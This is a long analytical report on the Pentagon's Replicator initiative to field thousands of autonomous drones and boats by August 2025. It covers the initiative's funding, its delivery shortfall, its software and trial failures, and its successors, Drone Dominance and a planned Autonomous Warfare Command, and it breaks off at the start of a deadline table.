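Hicks's team expected Replicator to cost about $500 million in each of its first two years. The team did not seek a new appropriation at the launch because the Pentagon had already submitted its request for fiscal year 2024, which began in October 2023. The first year's money had to come from existing budget lines or from reprogramming, moving money from one approved purpose to another.

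In July 2023 the Senate Appropriations Committee opposed letting the Pentagon start new programmes freely between budgets, saying this would "undermine the constitutional authority of the Congress" over spending. But it also complained that the Pentagon was not making full use of its existing power to reprogram funds. That left Hicks's team little alternative to reprogramming, which it thought could work if the services ran the purchases and the money moved through the usual channels.

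Those channels were slow. In fiscal year 2024 the Pentagon needed the consent of four committees to move more than $15 million of procurement money or 20% of a budget line, whichever was less. Congress also passed that year's budget six months late, in March 2024. Until then the department worked under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely freezes spending line by line. Hicks told reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2023) that the resolution was her ninth as deputy secretary.

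Some members of Congress worried about where the money would come from. At an October 2023 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024), Representative Mike Gallagher said his biggest concern was that it would come out of missile production. Hicks assured him that it would not, and the Pentagon offered money from accounts it was spending too slowly to use up. Inside the department, Haley and colleagues found, resistance was strongest when the services learned that they would have to fund much of Replicator themselves. For the second batch of systems, Hicks went further and told anyone who proposed a machine to find the money for it, but exempted software. Hicks and Sherman write that the sponsors did not seem to mind. Both findings could be true, since the offices that proposed machines may not have been the ones that had objected.

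The Congressional Research Service lists a $300 million request to reprogram 2023 money, $200 million in 2024 appropriations and a $500 million request for 2025. These add up to the $1 billion that Hicks announced in March 2024, but the first two probably overlap. According to Hicks and Sherman, Senate appropriators acted before the four committees had reviewed the reprogramming request, cancelling the money in the accounts that the Pentagon had offered and appropriating it again in the 2024 budget law. If the whole $200 million came from that cancelled money, the first two figures total about $300 million, not $500 million.

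Existing budget lines may have supplied the rest. Hicks and Sherman say the published figure for 2024, "more than $200,000,000", was deliberately lower than the real one. Senator Roger Wicker wrote in April 2025 that Replicator had spent $500 million, which suggests that first-year spending was close to the plan. Haley and colleagues say Congress approved the reprogramming. The insiders describe the procedure differently, but both accounts agree that the money was moved.

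In November 2023 Hicks put the cost at about 0.5% of the defence budget, which would have been more than $4 billion. This does not fit the other public figures at all, and was probably a slip or a very loose upper limit.

The second year's money was less secure. Congress never passed a regular defence budget for 2025 and kept the Pentagon on a continuing resolution for the whole year. A separate spending law on 4 July 2025, eight weeks before Replicator's deadline, included $500 million that Hicks and Sherman take to be the equivalent of the second-year funding.

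At the full Switchblade 600 price of about $231,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 4,300 and $500 million about 2,200. The first year's money would therefore have barely reached the target of "multiple thousands" even if the Pentagon had spent it all on Switchblades, and it also had to cover boats and other systems. In January 2025 many people working on Replicator outside the Pentagon thought its main problem was that it was too small, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*.

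DIU's own budget grew much faster, from $185 million in 2023 to $983 million in 2024, according to GAO. Most of that paid for other work, so it does not belong in Replicator's total. However, DIU did use some of its budget to start competitions for the second batch.

### What the Pentagon named and what it kept secret

Hicks approved the first batch, or tranche, shortly before Christmas 2023 and the second in the summer of 2024. The Pentagon announced them in May and November 2024. (Haley and colleagues date the first announcement to March, but the official release is dated 6 May.) To enter the first tranche, a system had to meet a need that regional commanders had identified, use technology that was mature or nearly so, and have a route to large-scale production. These criteria favoured machines that factories could already build. They set no minimum level of autonomy, so Replicator could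 meet its numerical target while making very little progress on autonomy.

The details below of the four confirmed systems come from Haley and colleagues.

| System | Tranche | Main user | Status before Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | First | Army | On the market since 2020 and already in Army use |
| Altius-600, armed version | Second | Marine Corps | Maker announced it in 2022 |
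| Ghost-X | Second | Army | On DIU's list of drones cleared for military use |
| C-100 | Second | Army | On the same list |

The first announcement named only the Switchblade and described the rest by type, as uncrewed boats, drones and counter-drone systems. Haley and colleagues add PRIME, a Navy project for small uncrewed boats, and the Enterprise Test Vehicle, an Air Force project to develop a cheap long-range weapon. The Congressional Research Service also lists the DroneHunter F700, but that belongs to Replicator's second, counter-drone phase. In the second tranche, Hicks emphasised software for communications, control and cooperation between machines more than before.

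The Pentagon never published quantities, the full list of systems or the value of each contract. Hicks wanted China to know that the machines were coming without knowing what they were. Chinese state television responded within days, showing a hologram of her in its studio. The rules on what officials could disclose were not ready until spring 2024, partly because DIU, which normally deals in commercial products, had no authority to classify anything. In November 2024 the Pentagon said it had considered more than 500 companies and made awards to over 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry.

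The secrecy made it harder for companies to prepare, because firms rarely expand a factory without knowing what the customer will order. As of December 2023, no company had yet increased production because of the initiative, according to a Defense News article reposted as MARTAC's *Replicator* (2023). Hicks and Sherman now think that announcing the total budget earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of the planned machines arrived, because the only public target was "multiple thousands".

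### What people expected in 2023

Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, led a review of the services' existing programmes that gave Replicator's planners reason to think two years was enough. They concluded that the existing budget and the 2024 request contained enough suitable machines for the first 12 months, and that they could put what they needed for the second 12 months in the 2025 request. The phrase "multiple thousands" came from this analysis.

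They also had a precedent in the MRAP, a mine-resistant armoured vehicle. Gates had ordered tens of thousands of them for Iraq and Afghanistan, although he recalled that not one senior official supported him. Casualties were about 75% lower in MRAPs than in the Humvees troops had used before. In 2009 Congress's auditors attributed the programme's success to proven technology, minimal requirements, and a decision to produce, test and field the vehicles at the same time. Replicator's planners also looked for mature products and ran steps in parallel, with a senior leader pushing the effort.

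But the comparison is weaker on money and technology. Gates was buying for a war with an almost unlimited budget, and a former MRAP manager wrote that such conditions "cannot be replicated on most acquisition programs". The MRAP was also a finished vehicle, whereas Replicator's machines would eventually need software to work together. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the October hearing that the fast wartime purchases had each required the defence secretary to step in directly. Replicator relied instead on the deputy secretary, who left office seven months before the deadline.

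Bill Greenwalt, a defence procurement specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, gave the most detailed pessimistic forecast. In *DOD's Replicator Program*, his written testimony for the same hearing, Greenwalt (2023) called the Pentagon's acquisition system "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines", except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal rules. He estimated that setting a requirement takes two to three years, the budget process another three, choosing a supplier almost two, and building a production line 18 to 24 months. Together these steps take roughly eight and a half to ten years, but Replicator had at most two.

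Greenwalt concluded that Replicator's objectives "can be achieved" with money, a change of culture and full use of the legal shortcuts that Congress had already provided. Hicks used several of those shortcuts, and her steering group cut the early stages to a few months. Greenwalt also thought that reprogramming was "probably not practical" because Congress would take too long. He was nearly right, since the money came only when appropriators bypassed the normal review, almost seven months after the launch.

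Better procedure could do less to speed up manufacturing. Greenwalt warned that companies start to tool up only once they have the money. Congress passed the first year's funds in March 2024, 17 months before the deadline, which was less than his minimum for a new production line. The second tranche had little more than a year. By his estimates, only machines already in production could arrive in large numbers on time. Asked at the hearing whether industry was ready to scale up, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, answered "not yet". He said the Pentagon had ordered so few uncrewed systems that companies had held back from investing.

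Replicator's designers relied on Congress passing budgets more or less normally. Hicks and Sherman defend this assumption as reasonable because the six-month delay in 2024 was the second longest on record for a defence budget. Some delay was almost certain, however. Haley and colleagues note that the Pentagon had begun a fiscal year with a regular budget only once since 2010, and any wait would use up part of Replicator's fixed 24-month schedule. For the second phase, the Pentagon planned to start the 24-month clock only after Congress had provided the money.

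## What Replicator delivered by August 2025, and why it fell short

The best public estimate of what Replicator delivered comes from one person, T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the initiative's first phase at DIU. He left in June 2025, about two months before the deadline. At an event that August, transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he said that by his departure his team had delivered "hundreds of drones to war fighters" and put "thousands more on contract". He considered this a win and "sort of mission accomplished".

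### Ordered, delivered and fielded

Official statements about Replicator's progress refer to different stages, and several of them are forecasts.

| When | Who | Statement | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Kathleen Hicks | First machines have reached troops | Delivered, no number |
| January 2025 | Hicks | "On track" to meet the goal | Forecast |
| June 2025 | Pete Hegseth, Secretary of Defense | "Enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands | Progress, no number |
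| August 2025 | Allen, on the position in June | Hundreds delivered, thousands more ordered | Delivered and on contract |
| August 2025 | DIU, in Haley and colleagues | On track to deliver the planned quantity | Forecast |
| January 2026 | Congressional Research Service | "Only hundreds" by summer 2025 | Fielded, but apparently based on Allen |

Hegseth's written testimony of 18 June, which Hicks and Sherman quote, reported strides "toward" thousands of systems, with thousands more planned in the 2026 budget. It did not confirm that thousands had arrived, and Allen's figure for the same month suggests that the total was still far short of that number.

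The Congressional Research Service attributes "only hundreds" to a former defence official and links to the Brookings event where Allen spoke, so its figure is not a second count. Allen was talking there about deliveries, not about how many machines trained units had. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* refers to several current and former officials who suggested a total in the hundreds, but Allen is the only one it names with a figure. Haley and colleagues cite a DIU official for "hundreds" of Switchblades alone, which may be a narrower version of Allen's statement.

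With orders in place and production rising, the Pentagon could have caught up in the last two months, but no official has said that it did. Even if "hundreds" meant 900, it would have needed another 1,100 machines by the end of August to reach 2,000, the lowest number that "multiple thousands" could reasonably mean. That is more than it had received in the previous 13 months. Pentagon officials declined to give DefenseScoop an update after the deadline, and they did not answer when The Washington Times (2025) asked in November how much they had spent on Replicator contracts. Hicks and Sherman, writing in June 2026, had no newer figure.

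There is no public count of machines fielded in the full sense, though at least one Army brigade seems to have fielded some. According to Allen, its commander had no modern drones when he took over in 2024. Through Replicator he received Switchblade 600s and two kinds of reconnaissance drone, the Ghost-X and the C-100, and in exercises he found them among his most lethal systems. His staff then spent about an hour telling the Replicator office what still needed fixing.

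The quantities remain classified, and so does the only official review of whether the machines suit their purpose, the DOD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025), or DODIG-2025-150. The inspector general issued it on 2 September 2025 and has not released a redacted version. Four months later, the Congressional Research Service still described the review as ongoing. Its title suggests that it covers only whether the first batch of machines meets the needs of Indo-Pacific Command, so it might not establish the quantities even if the Pentagon published it.

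### Late money and slow factories

Some of the causes would have delayed an order for conventional equipment just as much. Congress passed both years' funds late, and machines ordered with the second year's money could hardly have arrived in time. Haley and colleagues found that DIU spent far more effort than it had expected on winning over the appropriations committees, which kept asking for detailed updates after they had approved the money. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) also blames inconsistent funding, along with criticism from Congress and the lack of a permanent home for the initiative.

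Aditi Kumar, who was DIU's principal deputy director until early 2025, said at Brookings that the team had not seen the budget as the constraint, because it could use money that other programmes were failing to spend. She was referring to the amount of money, but the main problem was its timing. By June 2025 the Pentagon had found enough to order thousands of machines, but probably too late for most of them to arrive by August.

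Some production lines also started from almost nothing. Kumar recalled that AeroVironment was still making Switchblade 600s "in the single digits", although officials considered the weapon ready to scale up. In March 2025 the company reported that high winds and wildfires in Southern California had interrupted its manufacturing and supply chain. Hicks and Sherman mention this in a note but add that AeroVironment was only one of several suppliers.

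Battery supply is a weaker explanation for the shortfall. Allen said almost all the minerals batteries depend on are processed in China and Malaysia. But Kumar thought Replicator's orders were too small to seriously strain the supply chain, though orders for hundreds of thousands of drones would.

The choice of machines also held the number down. Reuters reported on 20 August 2025 that an American autonomous speedboat could cost as much as a few million dollars, compared with about $250,000 for the mostly remote-controlled boats that Ukraine uses. At an assumed $2 million, one boat costs as much as eight or nine Switchblades at their full price of about $231,000 each. Autonomy may account for part of the price difference, since the Navy wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, but Reuters does not break the price down.

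### Machines that were unready or unsuitable

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that some Replicator machines were unreliable, while others were too expensive or too slow to build for the Pentagon to buy enough of them. According to *Pentagon’s Plan to Field AI-Powered Drones on the Battlefield Hits Snags*, The Defense Post's summary of the Journal's findings, some insiders blamed the armed services for pushing systems that were not ready.

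Kumar's account suggests that some of this was deliberate. Besides products that factories could quickly make in larger numbers, DIU bought new designs from young companies. It knew that some of these designs might not reach hundreds or thousands of machines within two years, but it wanted more suppliers in the long run. "Let's scale what's scalable", she told the Journal, as quoted by WJBC, a radio station. This is a sensible way to build up an industry, but it makes it harder to deliver a promised number of machines by a set date, because money spent on new designs cannot buy machines that factories are already making.

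William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, told Responsible Statecraft that the delays were "totally predictable" and that the Pentagon had never made comparable progress on new weapons within 18 months. The MRAP armoured vehicle is at least a partial exception, but its makers used proven technology, which supports his wider point that new technology needs adequate testing.

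A drone or boat can also arrive on time and count towards the number delivered, but have too short a range to help in the war that Hicks had in mind. Michael O'Hanlon, who chaired the Brookings event, recalled that Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, had warned in 2024 against getting too caught up in short-range drones. Paparo's theatre is about 8,000 miles across in each direction. DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025), another summary of the Journal's report, mentions a boat whose range was too short for the Pacific. The brigade commander whom Allen described had shown his drones to Hegseth in Poland, where distances are much shorter.

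Experience in Ukraine also raised doubts about some suppliers. RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's drones in 2024 because they often lost communications and could not strike their targets. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets.

Most of these problems are common in weapons buying. An unreliable motor or a high price would delay a crewed boat too. Autonomy adds to them when the software that steers the machine or recognises its targets is immature.

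### Failures in trials at sea and in the air

Software failed in trials, most visibly at sea. In July 2025 the Navy tested drone boats from rival companies Saronic and BlackSea off California. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

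A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both accidents. Part of the problem was communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. DIU then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software and said it stood behind its product. RazomUA reports that some boats running Lattice, Anduril's control software, lost control and went into a fail-safe mode during a Navy exercise in May 2025. The failures listed by DroneXL include a BlackSea boat left adrift, a delayed Anduril launch and software that did not recognise its targets.

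Buying the software and hull separately makes accidents like these harder to investigate, because each company has a reason to blame another. Haley and colleagues explain that DIU separated the two so that more companies could compete and updates could come faster. Firms that build complete systems argue that a machine is more reliable if one company controls both parts.

These accidents are better evidence of how ready the software was than of why machines were missing. Deliveries were only in the hundreds when Allen left, and the July collision happened later, so it cannot explain that shortfall. It does show that, a month before the deadline, boats from different makers still could not share a stretch of water safely. "They're blowing up some boats", Kumar said of the tests, and she called this the kind of risk that comes with pushing autonomy forward. She is right that testing generally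 carries such risk, but a programme that promised fielded machines by August needed to have made most of these mistakes earlier.

Two types of Anduril drone that Replicator bought, the Altius and the Ghost-X, have crashed during tests or training. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, an Altius launched from an aircraft fell about 8,000 feet to the ground, and another spiralled down in a separate test, according to Mid Bay News. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* adds that a Ghost-X fell out of control during Army training in Germany in January 2025. Anduril called the failures isolated examples among hundreds of tests. Neither outlet gives a cause, and a broken part can bring down a drone as easily as bad software, so these crashes don't show that autonomy failed.

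### Software for a mixed fleet

Replicator's managers came to see software as the harder problem. When Hicks promised multiple thousands of machines, "we all went to hardware", said Kumar, who wished she had thought about software earlier. Thousands of machines are not much help to a commander who cannot direct them together. The Journal reported that the Pentagon had struggled to find software that could coordinate large numbers of drones from different companies well enough to find and possibly strike a target. Kumar thought coordination becomes much harder at around 30 machines.

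Developers also needed data, and the Pentagon had huge amounts of it but not in one place. Allen's team spent about six months collecting test results, records from units in the field and theoretical work on future wars before much of the development could go ahead.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute had warned of something like this in October 2023. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, he advised the Pentagon to focus on combining existing machines with existing units, and wrote that Replicator "should pursue adaptability, not mass". DIU moved partway in this direction by putting more emphasis on software in the second batch, but much of the two years had passed by then.

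Integration is the cause most directly related to autonomy, but it probably explains little of the shortfall in numbers. A soldier can launch one Switchblade at one target, and AeroVironment could deliver thousands of them without software to connect them to boats or other drones. Integration slowed deliveries mainly by competing for resources, and Kumar said DIU spent a lot of them on data, command software and joint tests. It had a larger effect on how the machines worked together, because the Pentagon could have bought all it wanted and still needed people to coordinate them.

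### Training, repairs and places to test

Before a service can field drones, it must train operators, stock spare parts, decide which units get the drones, and write doctrine, the agreed way a force fights. Haley and colleagues call these preparations the biggest bureaucratic obstacle to fielding new equipment quickly, and the services began planning them late. Still, the first units had finished training on their new equipment by August 2024.

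Repairs and updates were a problem even for drones that commanders were willing to lose. Security rules and limited bandwidth prevented remote software updates, so the manufacturers' technicians had to travel to the drones, sometimes in places that were hard to reach. The services had to pay for this upkeep from their annual budgets. It was also unclear who would maintain software that several services shared. Kumar described this as a question that arose from Replicator and that the department still had to answer.

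The Pentagon was also short of places to test, and it had built most of its ranges for crewed vehicles. Haley and colleagues found that the shortage put pressure on the schedule and made it harder to check whether machines met contract requirements.

Any new weapon needs instructors and spare parts. David Berger, a retired general who led the Marine Corps until 2023, pointed out at Brookings that training schools sometimes need new equipment before front-line units do. Autonomy adds to the training work because the software changes often, and operators may have to relearn what the machine will do after each change.

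### Did Replicator succeed?

Hicks and Sherman defend Replicator mainly as a new way of working. Sherman liked the name because it suggested both large numbers of machines and a process the Pentagon could repeat for other equipment. They write that the initiative was on track when they left in January 2025, and that they have known only what is public since then. They don't know whether industry delivered enough by the deadline: "We cannot say for sure; if not, we cannot say why." They think the Pentagon may have reached the goal since.

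In the initiative's favor, they argue that its core outlived a change of president and party. Hegseth's Pentagon rejected many of its predecessor's projects but kept this one, and in September 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "Replicator will continue". Hicks and Sherman estimate that Congress provided $4 billion to $8 billion in the July 2025 spending law for more of the kinds of machine that Replicator had chosen, compared with about $1 billion for the original two years. Hicks had said in March 2024 that she wanted the first investment to lower barriers so that the services would then spend much more on autonomy themselves. The process was also repeated in a second phase, which bought its first counter-drone equipment in January 2026.

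Hicks and Sherman find Paparo's testimony the most reassuring. Asked about Replicator in December 2025, he quoted the film *Young Frankenstein*, "It's alive." He said his command was holding live exercises with it in secure spaces and had made "even greater strides in the most recent months". His opinion matters a good deal because Indo-Pacific Command was the intended user. But Hicks and Sherman quote no figure from him, and by then a new group under Special Operations Command had taken over the work. Defense One reports that the Pentagon officially dissolved Replicator. Both statements can be true if the Pentagon dropped the name and closed the office but kept the machines, the funding and the exercises.

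The people who ran Replicator point to changes in how the Pentagon buys equipment. Allen expects its most important effect to be at sea. He says the Navy learned to use DIU's fast competitions and is on course to have a fleet of uncrewed surface vessels that will probably be the world's largest by the late 2020s. Kumar mentions procedures that other programmes can reuse, such as a way for small suppliers to meet cybersecurity standards.

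The emphasis on process dates from the launch in 2023, when, according to Haley and colleagues, Replicator's aims included a stronger drone industry and a faster Pentagon. But the only promise Hicks made with a number and a date was to field multiple thousands of machines in several domains. Replicator did buy machines for both air and sea, but on the public evidence it missed the number, even if the Pentagon's process improved.

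It is harder to judge whether the process worked. The Pentagon's speed in the second phase is a better test than the extra money, because the war in Ukraine would have raised American demand for drones even without Replicator. Troops received the first machines about nine months after the first phase was launched, but the Pentagon took more than 15 months after announcing the second phase to make its first purchase. The comparison is a little unfair, since the administration changed in between and planners had always meant the second phase to wait for the 2026 budget. Still, the first phase had shown that the Pentagon could start without waiting for a new budget.

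Replicator's former managers disagree somewhat about how widely its method can be used. Kumar does not think it works without a very senior official pushing it. Allen agreed that a deputy secretary could not personally direct fifty such efforts, but he thought the services were already moving toward running the equivalent of five or six on their own.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, and Isaac Flanagan argue that the Pentagon bought hardware without a way of fighting with it, a criticism that would apply even if every machine had arrived on time. Kumar's admission that everyone went to hardware first supports them, as do the late plans for training. But she also said that the regional commands were responsible for working out how to use the machines, and Paparo's exercises suggest that this work was well under way by the end of 2025. Berger would defend buying hardware first, because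 he wants to give troops a "60% solution" early and let them find out what works, much as the Army brigade did when it drew up its long list of faults.

Berger has a point, because nobody can write a good manual for a drone that no unit has used. But Hicks promised to field these systems, and a unit with no training, spare parts or agreed way of using its drones has only taken delivery of them. The missing doctrine is therefore a failure to meet part of the 2023 goal itself, and far fewer systems may have been fully fielded by August 2025 than were delivered.

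## What replaced Replicator: bulk drone purchases and a new command

The Pentagon divided Replicator's work among several offices in 2025, then spent much of 2026 bringing them back together. Meanwhile, it began buying far cheaper drones in far larger numbers.

### Where the people, money and aims went

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, formed in 2025, grew out of Replicator and took over its main work on autonomous machines. Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401) took over Replicator's second phase, on defence against small drones. DIU moved on to the Drone Dominance Program, which buys small one-way attack drones in bulk. In March 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard from Owen West and Travis Metz about Drone Dominance and from Major General Stephen Marks about the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. By June, West was DIU's director and Metz was its deputy director.

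Drone Dominance has about as much money as Replicator had, but its goal is more than 200,000 drones rather than multiple thousands. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* describes it as a two-year, $1.1 billion effort. The July 2025 spending law provided $1 billion for it, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The Pentagon's wider plans for autonomous warfare cost about 50 times as much as Drone Dominance, at $54 billion according to a 2026 Defense One headline.

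Drone Dominance also changed the purpose from countering China to arming infantry. Its longest-range drones so far need to reach only about 20 kilometres, half the range of a Switchblade 600's link to its operator. Admiral Paparo's warning about short-range drones in the Pacific applies even more strongly to these drones.

In the summer of 2026 Hegseth put nearly all the Pentagon's drone programmes under one official, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. The office covers small and medium drones, boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems, and the AI and swarming software that guides them (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). JIATF-401 moved under it. Colonel Michael Penn, a former subordinate of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said in October that the group had followed and become Joint Task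 Force-Autonomous Warfare (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*). CCA stayed with the Air Force because the new office has no authority over the largest programmes, which follow a separate approval process set in law.

### How Drone Dominance buys

Under Replicator, officials chose the machines and kept most of the list secret. Under Drone Dominance, they publish the price and quantity first, then have companies compete for the orders in trials called Gauntlets. Four are planned, about six months apart. Companies "will bear development and manufacturing risk", officials wrote in a notice quoted by DefenseScoop.

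The rules for the second round are in S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026). Companies could enter a long-range contest, with targets 5 to 20 kilometres away, or one for fighting in buildings, trenches and tunnels at under 2 kilometres, or both. The competition then ran in steps:

1. Companies brought at least 20 drones to a qualifying event at their own expense, and their own pilots flew them. A long-range drone had to fly at least 10 kilometres. A close-quarters drone had to enter a building through a window and reach the next room despite radio interference.
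2. About ten entrants in each contest would receive a paid order for 120 drones. Any company that delivered late was out and lost the payment.
3. Military operators trained on the drones for about three days, then flew them in the Gauntlet itself, in scenarios that the companies had not seen in full.
4. Officials ranked the entrants on performance, the operators' opinions, production capacity and where the parts came from. The top five in each contest would receive orders ranging from 8,000 drones for first place to 4,000 for fifth.

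Winners must deliver half the order within two and a half months and the rest within five. The Pentagon pays 20% less for drones that arrive up to three months late, and after that it can cancel the remainder. A company that won an order for 8,000 long-range drones and delivered half of them late would lose $3.6 million, not counting munitions.

The original plan was for prices to fall steadily, from $5,000 a drone in the first phase to $2,300 in the last, as the number of winners shrank from 12 to 5. By June 2026 the War Department was aiming for about $3,000. The second-phase price is $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for a close-quarters one, and a munition adds $3,250. An armed long-range drone costs $7,750, more than 40% of which is the munition.

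Companies must supply munitions for at least 60% of the drones in an order, and a quarter of those munitions are for training. An order for 60,000 drones could therefore include as few as 27,000 live warheads. At that minimum, the order would cost about $357 million, or $5,950 per drone, compared with $5,000 in the first phase, although the two prices may not cover the same equipment. DIU says the second batch is cheaper, which is safest to read as a claim about the drone without munitions.

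The programme would need lower prices to reach its goal of 200,000 drones. If the first phase costs its planned $150 million, the second costs $357 million, and the Pentagon spends $32 million on a side competition for reusable bomber drones, about $561 million will remain. To get from 90,000 drones to 200,000, the programme could then pay about $5,100 each, including munitions, which is roughly 14% less than the second-phase average. The Army article gave an earlier goal of about 340,000 drones, which would now require a price of about $2,200, below even the lowest in the original plan.

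### What the first two Gauntlets produced

The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. Its two main tests were likely to be a 10-kilometre strike over open ground and a 1-kilometre strike in a mock town, according to a notice quoted by DefenseScoop. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* reports that the Pentagon selected 11 of the 26 participating companies for orders. The second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson, Colorado, ended in September after 1,858 flights by 23 types of drone. Perennial Autonomy won the long-range contest and Neros won the close-quarters one, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

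DIU emphasised the improvement in range. Only 24% of drones reached 10 kilometres in the first Gauntlet, whereas all 11 long-range types reached 15 kilometres in the second. Some of this improvement is probably real, but the comparison overstates it because the qualifying event had already removed drones that could not fly 10 kilometres. A type may also count as having reached 15 kilometres even if some of its flights fell short.

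Production has been a bigger problem than the drones themselves. Officials have repeatedly said they ordered 30,000 drones in the first phase, but Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the programme's website showed 20,000 in June, partly because one winner had no contract yet. By 25 August the total ordered was 22,320, of which 13,440 had arrived, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Only three of the 11 companies had finished. The likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with American limits on Chinese components.

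| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Drones planned | 30,000 | About 60,000 |
| Price per drone | $5,000 | $4,500 long-range, $3,500 close-quarters |
| On contract | 22,320 by 25 August 2026 | Orders planned for September 2026 |
| Delivered | 13,440 by 25 August 2026 | First half due 2.5 months after the order |

If the Pentagon placed the second set of orders in late September, the first 30,000 drones are due in mid-December. They also have to meet stricter sourcing rules, which now bar Chinese batteries and motors. The summer's delays may well be repeated.

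Even so, 13,440 drones are many times the "hundreds" that Replicator had delivered by June 2025. Lower prices explain much of the difference. At $5,000 each, the 13,440 drones cost about $67 million, almost exactly what the Army requested in 2026 for 294 Switchblade 600s and their equipment. The number is still small compared with wartime production. A manager at Skycutter, the British company that won the first Gauntlet, told Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) that its Ukrainian partner makes 123,000 drones a month, a rate that would produce 13,440 in just over three days.

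It is less clear how many drones count as fielded. The department says Drone Dominance has sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the war with Iran (*Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*, 2026). But the second-phase price includes only six training sessions per order, for about 20 students each. Ten orders would train about 1,200 people for 60,000 drones, or one person for every 50 drones. The services also run their own courses, and one operator will use up many expendable drones. Still, a unit could easily receive its drones before it has enough trained operators.

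### How far people fly them by hand

The competition's rules do not require drones to use artificial intelligence, although the War Department describes the 200,000 it wants as "artificial intelligence-enabled". Most entries are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers by watching video from an onboard camera. The minimum for the second phase is a basic, manually piloted FPV drone, according to *Gauntlet II*, Inside Unmanned Systems' report on a public session with Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who handles the programme's testing.

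In the first phase, officials judged the drones mainly on whether they completed the strikes, what they cost, how easily soldiers could use them and whether factories could make more. Operators can control Skycutter's winning drone through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it. The cable protects against jamming, so the operator can keep manual control all the way to the target. The Skycutter manager thought many rival designs were "quite overengineered".

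The second phase gave companies more reason to add autonomy. Officials wrote that they expected drones with advanced features to do better than purely manual ones, and they named several that could help:

- software that locks on to a target in the camera image, or recognises targets automatically
- one operator controlling several drones
- finding a way to a search area without satellite navigation, or continuing the mission after the radio link fails

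None of these is required, and the rankings do not show how much they helped, because the Pentagon does not publish its scoring method. Perennial Autonomy's name does not show what its drone does on its own.

These features also differ in what they take over from the operator. If a soldier picks out a truck and the software then steers the drone into it, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. It is still semi-autonomous if the radio link fails during the final approach, because a person has already chosen the truck. But if the link fails while the drone is still searching, and the drone then attacks a truck nobody selected, it is an autonomous weapon. "Continuing the mission" could describe either case. In the published long-range scenarios, operators must identify and track targets, which suggests the semi-autonomous case.

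In the first phase, the Pentagon probably did buy more machines that do less on average. A manually flown FPV does less on its own than the newer Switchblade, which has onboard target recognition. But buying 13,000 simple drones does not remove any functions from the machines that already had them. The Pentagon also kept working on swarm-control software through Swarm Forge, a project led by Penn's Task Force Easy, which develops small attack drones and ground robots. The total amount of work delegated to machines may therefore have grown even as the average per drone fell.

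The second phase may reverse the fall in the average, since jamming pushes designers towards either fibre-optic cable or better software. American supplies of fibre are limited, and attendees at Burkardt's session were told that a spool costs from $100 to $1,000, depending on the country it comes from. At $1,000, the cable would account for 22% of the price of a long-range drone, which would favour software for large orders if it can run on a cheap drone.

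### What Autonomous Warfare Command would change

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command directs forces from several services. Most cover a region of the world, but this one would be "functional", meaning it would specialise in one kind of work everywhere. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would have its own budget and the power to buy equipment, which normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. Each service would set up a component command beneath it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

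West and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command. They also run the portfolio manager's office and report directly to Hegseth. Replicator depended on a deputy secretary, so this effort has a more powerful sponsor, but it could suffer in the same way if Hegseth left.

West and Strasiser set the timetable in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

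| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
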